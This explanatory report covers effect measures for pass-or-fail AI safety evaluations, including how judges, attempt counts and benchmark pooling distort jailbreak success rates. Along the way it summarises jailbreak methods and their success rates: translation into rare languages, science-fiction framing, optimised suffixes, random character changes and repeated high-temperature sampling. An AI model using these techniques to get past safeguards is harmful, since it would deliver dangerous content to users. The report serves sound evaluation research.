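# Effect measures for pass-or-fail AI safety evaluations, and what happens to them when benchmarks are pooled

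## Pass-or-fail results and the numbers used to compare them

An effect measure is a number that compares how often something happens under two conditions, such as how often patients have a stroke with and without a drug, or how often a language model gives a harmful answer before and after its developer retrains it. Most common effect measures come from medicine and epidemiology. They can also be used for AI safety evaluations because many of those evaluations have only two possible outcomes for each prompt, such as whether the model refused or complied, or whether a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) worked.

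There are several ways to compare two such results, and they give different impressions. If a safety update cuts the share of successful attacks from 50% to 10%, its developer can truthfully use the same counts to report a fall of 40 percentage points, a fall of 80%, odds of a successful attack one-ninth as high, or a share of safe responses 1.8 times as high. When starting rates differ, the choice of measure can change where an update appears to have worked best. Merging several benchmarks can also change the odds ratio, even if it was the same on each one.

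### From a response to a 0 or a 1

A pass-or-fail evaluation uses a suite, which is a fixed set of prompts with its own scoring rule. The tester sends each prompt to the model, then gives the prompt and response to a judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function that takes a prompt and its response and returns 1 if the response meets the criteria for a successful attack, and 0 if it does not. The judge can be a person, a simple program that searches the response for certain phrases, or a second language model with grading instructions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes a separate model that grades whether Grok 4.20 assisted with each harmful request or refused it.

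The event is the outcome scored 1. In this report, that means an unsafe response or a successful attack unless the text says otherwise. The event rate is the average of the zeros and ones. When the prompts are attacks with harmful goals, researchers usually call this rate the attack success rate (ASR).

Judges often give more detailed results than a yes or no, so researchers must decide which results count as failures. In *Cooking Up Risks* (2026), a benchmark on food safety, a model grades each response 0, 1 or 2, where 0 counts as safe and both 1 and 2 count as successful attacks. If only a 2 counted, the ASR could fall without a change in any response. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, some question-and-answer pairs remain disputed. The unsafe-response rate excludes these pairs and is the number of unsafe responses divided by the total number of safe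 and unsafe ones. The benchmark counts three empty responses as safe refusals.

A model's refusal rate can also differ from its rate of safe responses. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports both rates for eight models on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The rates are close for Qwen-7B-Chat, with 100.0% safe responses and 99.4% explicit refusals. For Pangu-Embedded-7B-Think, 75.0% of responses are safe but 86.2% are refusals, so at least 11.2% of its responses must have counted as both refusals and unsafe. A tester who counted every non-refusal as the event would report an event rate of 13.8% for this model, while a tester who counted unsafe responses would report 25.0%. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, most jailbreaking studies treat safety as refusal to comply with harmful prompts, though researchers increasingly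 question that practice.

Whether a refusal is correct depends on the prompt. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) deals with guardrails, which are filters that either block a user's query or let it pass. A pass is a missed attack if the query is malicious and the correct decision if it is benign, so the paper computes separate rates for malicious and benign queries. The same applies to a model's own refusals, because developers want it to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, an error called over-refusal. A model that refused everything would do perfectly on harmful prompts and as badly as possible on harmless ones, so a single "refusal rate" over a mixture of both would be close to meaningless.

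Developers also differ in whether they report failures or passes. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) gives the response rate on harmful queries, where lower is better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts on which the response did not facilitate the harm, where higher is better. The choice matters a good deal for a ratio of two rates, but hardly at all for a single rate, which can be converted by subtracting it from 100%.

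### The two-by-two table

Suppose a developer tests a model before and after a safety update on two suites of 1,000 harmful prompts each. In suite S, successful attacks fall from 500 to 100. In suite T, where the attacks are harder to resist, they fall from 900 to 500. These invented counts are enough to show how the common measures differ.

| Suite and version | Successful attacks | Safe responses | Prompts |
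|---|---|---|---|
| S, after the update | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| S, before the update | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| T, after the update | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| T, before the update | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each suite gives one two-by-two table, with the two versions of the model as rows and the two outcomes as columns. There are a events and b non-events after the update, and c events and d non-events before it. The event rate after the update is p₁ = a/(a + b), and the baseline rate is p₀ = c/(c + d). All the measures below depend only on p₁ and p₀.

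Both versions answered the same prompts, so the tester also knows which prompts went from an unsafe answer to a safe one. The two-by-two table leaves out that information, which affects the precision of the estimates but not their values.

### The measures and their values

*Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) reviews the usual measures for clinical trials. The table applies its definitions to the two suites.

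| Measure | Formula | Possible values | No effect | Suite S | Suite T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference (RD) | p₁ − p₀ | −1 to 1 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Risk ratio (RR) | p₁ / p₀ | 0 upwards | 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Survival ratio | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) | 0 upwards | 1 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Odds ratio (OR) | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 0 upwards | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Number needed to treat (NNT) | 1 / RD, without the sign | 1 upwards | infinite | 2.5 | 2.5 |

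The risk difference is the easiest to read. A value of −0.40, or −40 percentage points, means 400 fewer successful attacks per 1,000 prompts.

The risk ratio (RR) is the event rate after the update divided by the baseline rate, p₀. It is one fifth for attacks on suite S and five ninths for attacks on suite T. Many reports convert it into a percentage reduction, 1 − RR, which is 80% for S and 44% for T. The ratio is undefined if the baseline rate is zero. It also cannot exceed 1/p₀, because no event rate can exceed 100%. Suite T has a baseline of 90%, so even an update that made every attack succeed would give a risk ratio of only 1.11.

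The survival ratio is the same calculation applied to the non-events, which here are safe responses. These become 1.8 times as common in S and five times as common in T. The name comes from trials in which the event is death. The ratio is undefined if every attack succeeded at baseline.

The odds ratio is the odds after the update divided by the odds before it, where odds are the number of events per non-event. Before the update, attacks on suite S succeed 500 times and fail 500 times, so the odds are 1. Afterwards they succeed 100 times and fail 900 times, so the odds are 1/9. In suite T the odds fall from 9 (900 to 100) to 1 (500 to 500). The odds ratio is therefore 1/9 for both suites. It can also be calculated directly from the table as ad/bc, which for suite S is (100 × 500)/(900 × 500). The odds ratio has no finite value if there were no successful attacks before the update or no safe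 responses after it.

Analysts often take the natural logarithm of the odds ratio so that 0 means no effect and equal-fold rises and falls are the same distance from 0. For example, a ninefold rise in the odds becomes 2.20, and a ninefold fall becomes −2.20.

The odds ratio is 1/9 in both suites, but the success rate is five times lower in suite S and 1.8 times lower in suite T. An odds ratio of 1/9 therefore doesn't mean that attacks are nine times less likely to succeed.

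The number needed to treat began as a way to make risk differences concrete for doctors. It is the average number of patients they must treat to prevent one additional bad outcome. In the example, replacing the old model with the updated one prevents one successful attack for every 2.5 attack prompts, on average. The strict formula gives −2.5 because the risk difference is negative, but Colnet and colleagues drop the minus sign in their worked example. If the treatment does harm, the measure is usually called the number needed to harm. The number needed to treat goes to infinity as the effect approaches zero, which makes its confidence interval hard to describe when a difference is not statistically significant.

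The update worked equally well on both suites when measured by the risk difference or the odds ratio, but not by the risk ratio or the survival ratio. The risk difference and the odds ratio agree here because of the chosen counts: safe responses in suite T rise from 100 to 500, while successful attacks in suite S fall from 500 to 100. Real data can easily show a different pattern. Colnet and colleagues give an example involving blood-pressure drugs and stroke, in which one group of patients has a baseline risk of 1.5% and another has 20%. The risk ratio is 0.6 in both groups, but the risk difference is −0.006 in the low-risk group and −0.080 in the high-risk group, the number needed to treat is 167 against 13, and the odds ratio is 0.60 against 0.55. Any claim that an effect is "the same everywhere" or "varies by group" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

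### Counting safe responses instead of unsafe ones

If the event is instead a safe response, the risk difference only changes sign, from −40 to +40 points. The odds ratio becomes its reciprocal, going from 1/9 to 9 in both suites, so it carries the same information whichever outcome the tester counts.

The risk ratio does not behave this way. When safe responses are counted instead of attacks, it becomes the survival ratio, which is 1.8 in suite S and 5 in suite T, whereas the reciprocals of the original risk ratios are 5 in S and 1.8 in T. (The same two numbers appear in the opposite order, again because the counts are mirrored.) Counting attacks therefore shows a larger relative improvement in suite S (an 80% reduction, against 44% in T), while counting safe responses shows a larger one in suite T (a fivefold increase, against 1.8-fold in S).

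Medical statisticians have argued about this for a long time. Colnet and colleagues quote Sheps, who wrote in 1958 of having to decide "whether we shall count the failures or the successes". They also give a short identity that ties the ratios together:

OR = RR / survival ratio

An odds ratio is the relative change in unsafe responses divided by the relative change in safe ones, so quite different pairs of changes can give the same odds ratio. In suite S it is 0.20/1.8 and in suite T it is 0.556/5, both equal to 1/9.

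### When an odds ratio is close to a risk ratio

The identity also explains when the two ratios nearly coincide. Written out, it is

OR = RR × (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)

If both event rates are small, 1 − p₀ and 1 − p₁ are both close to 1, so the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. With the risk ratio fixed at 0.20, the odds ratio is 0.11 for a fall from 50% to 10%, 0.18 for a fall from 10% to 2%, and 0.198 for a fall from 1% to 0.2%. Whenever there is an effect, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio, so reading it as a risk ratio exaggerates the change.

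Both rates have to be low for the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio. If a new attack raises the success rate from 5% to 50%, the risk ratio is 10 but the odds ratio is 19, even though the baseline rate is fairly low.

The approximation works for real results in Anthropic's system card. On single-turn harmful requests, sent through the programming interface without a system prompt, Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly 96.34% of the time and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, 97.46%. Their harmful response rates were therefore 3.66% and 2.54%. The risk difference is 1.12 percentage points, or one additional harmful response for about every 89 prompts. The risk ratio is 1.44 and the odds ratio is 1.46, close enough that confusing them would matter little.

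But the events are rare only if one counts harmful responses. If one counts harmless responses, as the card does, the risk ratio is 0.99 and the odds ratio is 0.69, so the odds ratio is a very poor approximation of the risk ratio for the same data. The choice also affects how large the change seems, since harmless responses became about 1% less common while harmful ones became 44% more common. Anthropic describes the newer model's harmless-response rate as slightly below that of recent models and attributes the gap mainly to conversations about illegal substances and disordered eating.

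The comparison reverses on benign prompts, where Opus 5 declined 0.09% and Opus 4.8 declined 0.35%. The risk ratio and the odds ratio are both 0.26. Opus 5 may be a little more willing to answer in general, but readers could not have seen signs of this in the results on harmful prompts alone.

### What the numbers refer to

A rate of 10% on suite S describes the results for 1,000 particular prompts, one model configuration and one judge, but people usually want to generalize beyond these. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability of attack success, which depends on the range of harmful goals, the attack conditions and the criteria for success.

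An estimand is the exact quantity to be estimated, including the set of prompts it refers to. A conditional effect holds something fixed, such as the prompt or the suite, while a marginal effect compares event rates averaged over a mix of prompts. The odds ratio of 1/9 in suite S is conditional on the suite but marginal over the 1,000 prompts in it.

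## Making the two success rates comparable

Switching from a risk ratio to an odds ratio won't fix a comparison between rates of different events. Before choosing a measure, a tester should check that both rates are for the same event, with the same prompts and the same number of attempts allowed, and that the judge errs equally often on both sides.

These checks follow from two conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). Conceptual coherence requires that a difference between the underlying probabilities of attack success be evidence for the claim in question. Measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately measure its own probability. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one would fail conceptual coherence however many patients it enrolled. Confidence intervals and significance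 tests only account for sampling variation, so they can't detect a failure of either condition.

### The same event and the same prompts

Two judges can give the same responses very different scores because they count different things as success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses just translated the request back into English, without refusing or giving any harmful help.

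The classifier found no successes for an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, while the language-model judge found a success rate of 37.3%, so the classifier wasn't just a compromise between the other two judges.

The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a result in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. The risk ratio of Haiku to Sonnet is 0.6 with the rule-based judge and 1.8 with the ChatGPT judge.

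The prompts also need to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political activities" prompts from a large jailbreak study and compared them with the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. Complying with one prompt would clearly have violated the policy, complying with two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers a harmless question has done nothing unsafe, but its answer still counts as a successful attack in the ASR.

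Even when all the prompts are harmful, ASR may be higher on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult-content prompts were easier to comply with. Both systems should therefore be tested on the same prompts. A later section covers suites that mix the categories in different proportions.

### Best of 392 against one response

An ASR usually measures the share of harmful goals achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. If a tester tries one goal 50 times and succeeds once, that goal usually counts as a success. More attempts can therefore raise the ASR without any change in the model or the attack.

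The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues comes from a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The first left the prompt alone and varied the settings that control how the model samples its words. The second added a suffix to the prompt and optimized that suffix over 500 steps. Huang and colleagues reported ASRs of 0.89 for the first attack and 0.31 for the second, and concluded that the first was more effective.

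However, the first attack had far more chances to succeed than the second. The researchers tried 49 settings and sampled eight responses with each, or 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge graded that one. For the second attack, they generated a single response per prompt. So 0.89 is roughly the share of prompts for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while 0.31 is the share for which the only response succeeded. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses.

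The two figures give a risk difference of 58 percentage points, a risk ratio of 2.9 and an odds ratio of 18, but none of these shows how much better one attack is than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would use 392 of the suffixes produced during the 500 steps and count a prompt as a success if any of them worked.

Another experiment was designed to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of extra attempts. It used the same 100 prompts, drew 49 responses per prompt with each setting, and added two higher temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). On the 13B chat model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts increased with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to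 succeed on any one attempt, but more prompts went from almost no chance to a small one, and a small chance per attempt can add up to a large chance over 49 attempts. On the smaller 7B chat model, the single-response rate also rose more clearly, so the settings themselves may matter more for that model.

In a second experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts from another study to the 7B model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The original study reported 88% for its best jailbreak on this model and less than 60% for most of the others, each with about 50 attempts. The judges weren't identical, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that some elaborate attacks do no better than sending the unmodified prompt repeatedly.

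You can't always tell from a success rate's label how a study counted attempts. In some papers, "Top-1" means the share of prompts on which at least one attack variant works. In others, it means the ASR of the single best variant across all prompts. If two variants each work on a different half of the prompts, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%. Studies also differ in whether researchers tuned the attack on the test prompts or on separate ones.

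### What repeated attempts do to each measure

Suppose an update halves the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 2% to 1%, on every prompt. If attempts are independent and p is the chance of success on each one, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

The table shows the results of this formula for both versions of the model. Its last column is ln(1 − P₁) / ln(1 − P₀), where P₁ is the ASR after the update and P₀ is the ASR before it.

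| Attempts | ASR before | ASR after | RD (points) | RR | Survival ratio | OR | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | −8.7 | 0.52 | 1.11 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.4% | −23.3 | 0.73 | 2.76 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | −0.7 | 0.99 | 160 | 0.006 | 0.50 |

As attempts increase, the risk ratio moves towards 1, making the update look less effective, while the odds ratio moves away from 1, making it look more effective. The risk difference grows to about 25 points at around 70 attempts, then shrinks as both rates approach 100%. A developer could truthfully report that the same update reduced successful attacks by 50%, 27% or less than 1%, depending on the number of attempts.

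Only the log ratio is the same whether it is calculated from p or from P. Since 1 − P = (1 − p)^K, ln(1 − P) = K × ln(1 − p), and K cancels when one version's logarithm is divided by the other's.

Some researchers use the opposite rule. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), an attack succeeds on a prompt only if every attempt works. The ASR then falls as attempts increase, and in the example above the risk ratio would fall from 0.50 with one attempt to 0.25 with two. This rule measures how reliable an attack is, whereas the more common rule suits an attacker who only needs to succeed once.

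### Why differences between prompts matter

The log ratio stayed constant because every prompt had the same chance of success. Real prompts differ in their chance of success, so the results at 100 attempts depend on how those chances are spread across prompts. In each row below, the update reduces the ASR from 2% to 1% with one attempt per prompt.

| What the update does | ASR before, 100 attempts | ASR after, 100 attempts | RD (points) | RR | OR | Log ratio |
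|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt goes from 2% to 1% | 86.7% | 63.4% | −23.3 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Half go from 4% to 2%, the rest are always safe | 49.2% | 43.4% | −5.8 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Half go from 2% to 0%, the rest stay at 2% | 86.7% | 43.4% | −43.4 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

In the second row, half the prompts are vulnerable and the other half never produce an unsafe response. As in the first row, the update halves the chance of success on each attempt for every vulnerable prompt. But after 100 attempts, both versions have produced an unsafe response to most of the vulnerable prompts. The non-success rate is an average of (1 − p)^K over prompts with different values of p, so K no longer cancels in the log ratio. In the third row, the update fully protects half the prompts and does nothing for the others. Here the risk ratio is the measure that stays at 0.50 however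 many attempts there are.

The effect at 100 attempts therefore can't be calculated from the average success rates at one attempt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the chance of success varies across prompts. It assumes that this chance follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the model gives an ASR of about 1 − C × N^(−α), where the constants C and α depend on the shape of the distribution. Under this model, the log ratio gradually approaches the ratio of the two systems' values of α as N grows, and the average one-attempt rates don't determine those values.

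In experiments on 159 harmful requests, an attack that randomly altered letters and capitalization was at first less successful against GPT-4.1-mini than one that used a trained model to write suffixes. By 15 attempts the random attack had overtaken the suffix attack, and by 1,000 it succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the suffix attack.

Feng and colleagues also tried to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simple method that treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate was off by 12.0 points, partly because it predicted that a request with no successes in the first 100 attempts would never succeed.

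### What judge errors do to each measure

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that really succeeded which it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. If a is the true success rate, the judge correctly marks a share TPR × a of all responses as successes and incorrectly marks a share FPR × (1 − a). The expected ASR, as Chouldechova and colleagues write it for one response per prompt, is therefore

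E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both systems, subtracting one expected ASR from the other cancels the first FPR term. The observed risk difference is then the true risk difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.03 shrinks every risk difference by 13%.

The ratios shrink by different factors. The table shows what this judge would report, on average, for the two invented suites from the previous section and for an update that reduces the rate of a rare failure from 2% to 1%.

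| Measure | Suite S (50% to 10%), true | Suite S, observed | Suite T (90% to 50%), true | Suite T, observed | Rare failure (2% to 1%), true | Rare failure, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD (points) | −40 | −34.8 | −40 | −34.8 | −1 | −0.87 |
| RR | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Survival ratio | 1.8 | 1.65 | 5 | 2.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| OR | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

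False positives distort the risk ratio most when failures are rare. The success rate measured with the judge is about 4.7% before the update and 3.9% after it, but most of these "successes" are false positives that the update couldn't have removed, so a true 50% reduction looks like an 18% reduction. False negatives similarly distort the survival ratio when safe responses are rare, as they were in suite T before the update.

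The true odds ratio is 1/9 in both suites, but the judge's errors make the measured value 0.15 in one and 0.20 in the other. A reader might wrongly conclude that the update worked better on suite S.

*SARSteer* (2025), which tests a safety method for audio-language models, reports data from which a real judge's error rates can be calculated. People and a language-model judge both labelled 500 responses. The judge caught 183 of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe, for a TPR of 98%, but also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, for an FPR of 14%. With these error rates, a fall in the true ASR from 2% to 1% would produce a measured risk ratio of about 0.94. *SARSteer* argues that because the judge overestimates risk, the benefit of the safety method is, if anything, underestimated. That follows if the judge has the same error rates with and without the method. If it doesn't, the measured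 difference between the two ASRs could be too large or too small, even if both ASRs are too high.

Judges can also underestimate the success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the bias is upward when the true rate is low and downward when it is high. For the judge in the table, the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 23%.

Researchers can correct for these errors by having people label a sample of responses, which gives estimates of the TPR and FPR. Rearranging the formula then gives the true rate:

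a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to adjust a safety threshold instead. With the judge above, a true failure rate of 5% corresponds to an observed rate of 7.35%, so a 5% threshold becomes 7.35% when testing the observed rate.

When failures are rare, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the estimated FPR. The TPR cancels out of the corrected risk ratio, which becomes (ASR₁ − FPR) / (ASR₀ − FPR), where ASR₀ and ASR₁ are the observed rates before and after the update. In the rare-failure example, an FPR estimate of exactly 3% gives the correct ratio of 0.50, but an estimate of 2.5% from the human-labelled sample gives 0.61, and 3.5% gives 0.30. A tester would need a lot of human labels to estimate the FPR that precisely.

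### When the judge treats the systems differently

If a judge's error rates differ between two systems, their measured attack success rates (ASRs) can differ even when their true rates are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which both systems have a true ASR of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured ASR is 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on A's responses, against 0.90 and 0.30 on B's. The judge misses more successful attacks on A and counts more failed attacks as successes on B. Comparing A with B gives a risk difference of −14 points, a risk ratio of 0.77 and an odds ratio of 0.57.

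Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to validate a judge. Arawjo (2026) similarly warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that significance tests on raw judge scores can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with people. He recommends using a small human-labelled sample to estimate the judge's bias and correct the results. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack.

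There is evidence that judges err unequally. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, one judge was 45% accurate for direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for direct requests to a larger Gemma model. These low figures don't measure the judge's general accuracy, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes most of the easy refusals. But a gap like this between two models can distort a comparison of their success rates.

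Attacks that make more attempts also give the judge more chances to record a false positive. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent, a judge with an FPR of 1% would wrongly count 39.5% of goals as successes after 50 attempts each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Under the same assumption, the judge with an FPR of 3% in the earlier example would report ASRs of 99.2% and 98.1% after 100 attempts, when the true figures are 86.7% and 63.4%. The difference would shrink from 23 points to about 1.

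In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest ASR. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful.

### Attack budgets and model settings

Nguyen and colleagues also studied how the configuration of the attack and the model affects results. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrote the request succeeded on 64% of goals, against 32% for the science-fiction attack. But the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 responses per goal, while the science-fiction attack generated only one. When both could generate up to five, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the science-fiction attack's rose to 66%. The risk ratio for the rewriting attack relative to the science-fiction attack fell from 2.0 to 0.24. The number of responses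 may not explain the whole reversal, since the change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one.

To test the effect of the model's settings, the researchers sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. With one response per request, the ASR had been 0% according to all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% with the refusal-phrase judge, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the language-model judge. It was about 42% in an informal manual review. Some responses that passed the weaker checks were incoherent text containing words from the request.

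The experiment didn't compare temperatures, so it can't show how much this setting contributed. The researchers also didn't repeat the full experiment or validate the language-model judge against independent labels. Still, the extra 99 attempts would have added nothing if the model always gave the same response to the same prompt, so a tester who turns off random sampling could miss failures that users would eventually see. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unmodified requests the same settings and number of responses as the attack, so if an attack gets five responses per goal, the tester should also ask the original question five times.

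## Choosing between risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio

Once two event rates are comparable, the best effect measure depends on how it will be used. A developer deciding whether to deploy an update needs the two rates and the risk difference. Someone describing what a safeguard does usually wants a relative measure, because it may stay the same for prompts with a different baseline rate. An analyst studying many factors at once often works with odds ratios and converts the results to rates at the end.

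Epidemiologists have argued since the 1950s about which measure is most likely to stay the same when the baseline rate changes. Much of that argument applies to language models, although some of the biological reasons don't.

### Deciding whether to deploy

Suppose one update cuts the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests from 2% to 1%, and another cuts it from 0.02% to 0.01%. Both have a risk ratio of 0.50. But if users send a million harmful requests a month, the first update prevents 10,000 unsafe responses and the second prevents 100. If each update also made the model refuse more harmless requests, the developer might accept that to prevent 10,000 unsafe responses but not to prevent 100.

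The risk difference is enough for this decision only if every prevented failure is worth the same. In *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) give the example of a treatment that lowers the risk of death by one percentage point. It saves the same number of people whether their baseline risk is 1% or 99%, so a decision maker who cares only about the expected number of survivors should value it equally in both groups. They note that the two absolute risks contain more information and also work for people with other preferences.

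In the invented example, the update lowers the attack success rate by 40 percentage points on both suites, but leaves it at 10% on suite S and 50% on suite T. A developer who refuses to release any model with a rate above 20% would need to know the remaining rates. Reporting the rates before and after the update provides this information and lets readers calculate the difference.

### Predicting the result on another suite

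Suppose the developer has tested the updated model on suite S but not on suite T, where the old model's rate was 90%. The developer can predict the updated model's rate on T by assuming that an effect measure has the same value on both suites. The table shows such predictions for suite T and for a third suite with a baseline of 10%.

| Measure assumed to match suite S | Predicted rate, suite T (baseline 90%) | Predicted rate, third suite (baseline 10%) |
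|---|---|---|
| RR of 0.20 | 18% | 2% |
| Survival ratio of 1.8 | 82% | impossible (162% safe responses) |
| OR of 1/9 | 50% | 1.2% |
| RD of −40 points | 50% | impossible (−30%) |

The predictions for suite T range from 18% to 82%, even though they all come from the same results on suite S. The actual rate on T was 50%, which the risk difference and the odds ratio both predict correctly. The two measures disagree on the third suite, where the risk difference predicts a fall of 40 points. That is impossible because only 10% of attacks succeeded to begin with.

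Doctors make this kind of prediction whenever they apply a trial result to a patient whose risk differs from that of the trial's participants. According to Huitfeldt and colleagues, the *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to reviewing medical trials, recommends multiplying the patient's baseline risk by the risk ratio. They think stability across groups should matter most when choosing a measure, because an easily understood number is of little use if it is wrong for the patient. A claim that an update "reduces successful attacks by 80%" could also be wrong if readers apply it to untested prompts.

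### What keeps each measure constant

Each measure stays constant under a different mechanism, so knowing how a safeguard or an attack works can help with the choice.

A filter that blocks a fixed share f of a model's harmful responses lowers the rate of harmful responses from p₀ to p₀ × (1 − f), so the risk ratio is 1 − f whatever the baseline. If the filter blocks 80% of harmful responses, the risk ratio is 0.20 on every suite.

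If an attack instead turns a fixed share m of refusals into harmful compliance and leaves other responses unchanged, the share of safe responses falls from 1 − p₀ to (1 − p₀) × (1 − m). The survival ratio is then 1 − m on every suite, while the risk ratio depends on the share of refusals before the attack.

The odds ratio stays constant if a change adds the same amount to the log-odds on every prompt, as can happen in a language model. The model picks each token (a word or part of a word) by giving every candidate a score, called a logit, and converting the scores into probabilities. At the standard temperature of 1, adding a constant c to one token's logit multiplies the odds of that token by e^c. If the first token decided whether the model refused, raising the refusal token's logit by 2.20 would multiply the odds of compliance by 1/9 on every prompt. The odds ratio for a whole suite could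 still differ from 1/9 if prompts had different baseline rates, as a later section explains.

| Change | Baseline rate | New rate | RD (points) | RR | Survival ratio | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops 80% of harmful completions | 10% | 2% | −8 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| Same filter | 50% | 10% | −40 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| Same filter | 90% | 18% | −72 | 0.20 | 8.2 | 0.02 |
| Attack turns 40% of refusals into compliance | 10% | 46% | +36 | 4.6 | 0.60 | 7.7 |
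| Same attack | 50% | 70% | +20 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 2.3 |
| Same attack | 90% | 94% | +4 | 1.04 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Log-odds fall by 2.20 | 10% | 1.2% | −8.8 | 0.12 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Same fall | 50% | 10% | −40 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| Same fall | 90% | 50% | −40 | 0.56 | 5 | 0.11 |

The risk difference stays constant across suites if a change affects the same share of all prompts in each. For example, if 40% of the prompts in every suite use one jailbreak template that always worked on the old model and never works on the new one, the rate falls by 40 points in every suite. A suite with a baseline of 10% can't contain that many successful prompts, which is why the earlier prediction of −30% was impossible.

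Real safeguards won't follow these rules exactly. A filter may catch most malware but miss most disinformation, so its risk ratio will depend on the mix of topics. An attack can also make some responses less harmful. For example, when Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation attack, the model often just returned the request in English. If the model would have answered some of those requests when asked plainly, the attack prevented some successes as well as producing others, and neither ratio would have a simple interpretation.

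### Letting the direction of the effect choose the ratio

In 1958, Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, proposed a rule for deciding whether to count failures or successes. She recommended the ordinary risk ratio for interventions that reduce the risk of a bad outcome and the survival ratio for those that increase it. In a passage that Colnet and colleagues quote, she wrote that the right denominator is "the number of persons who could have been affected by the factor in question".

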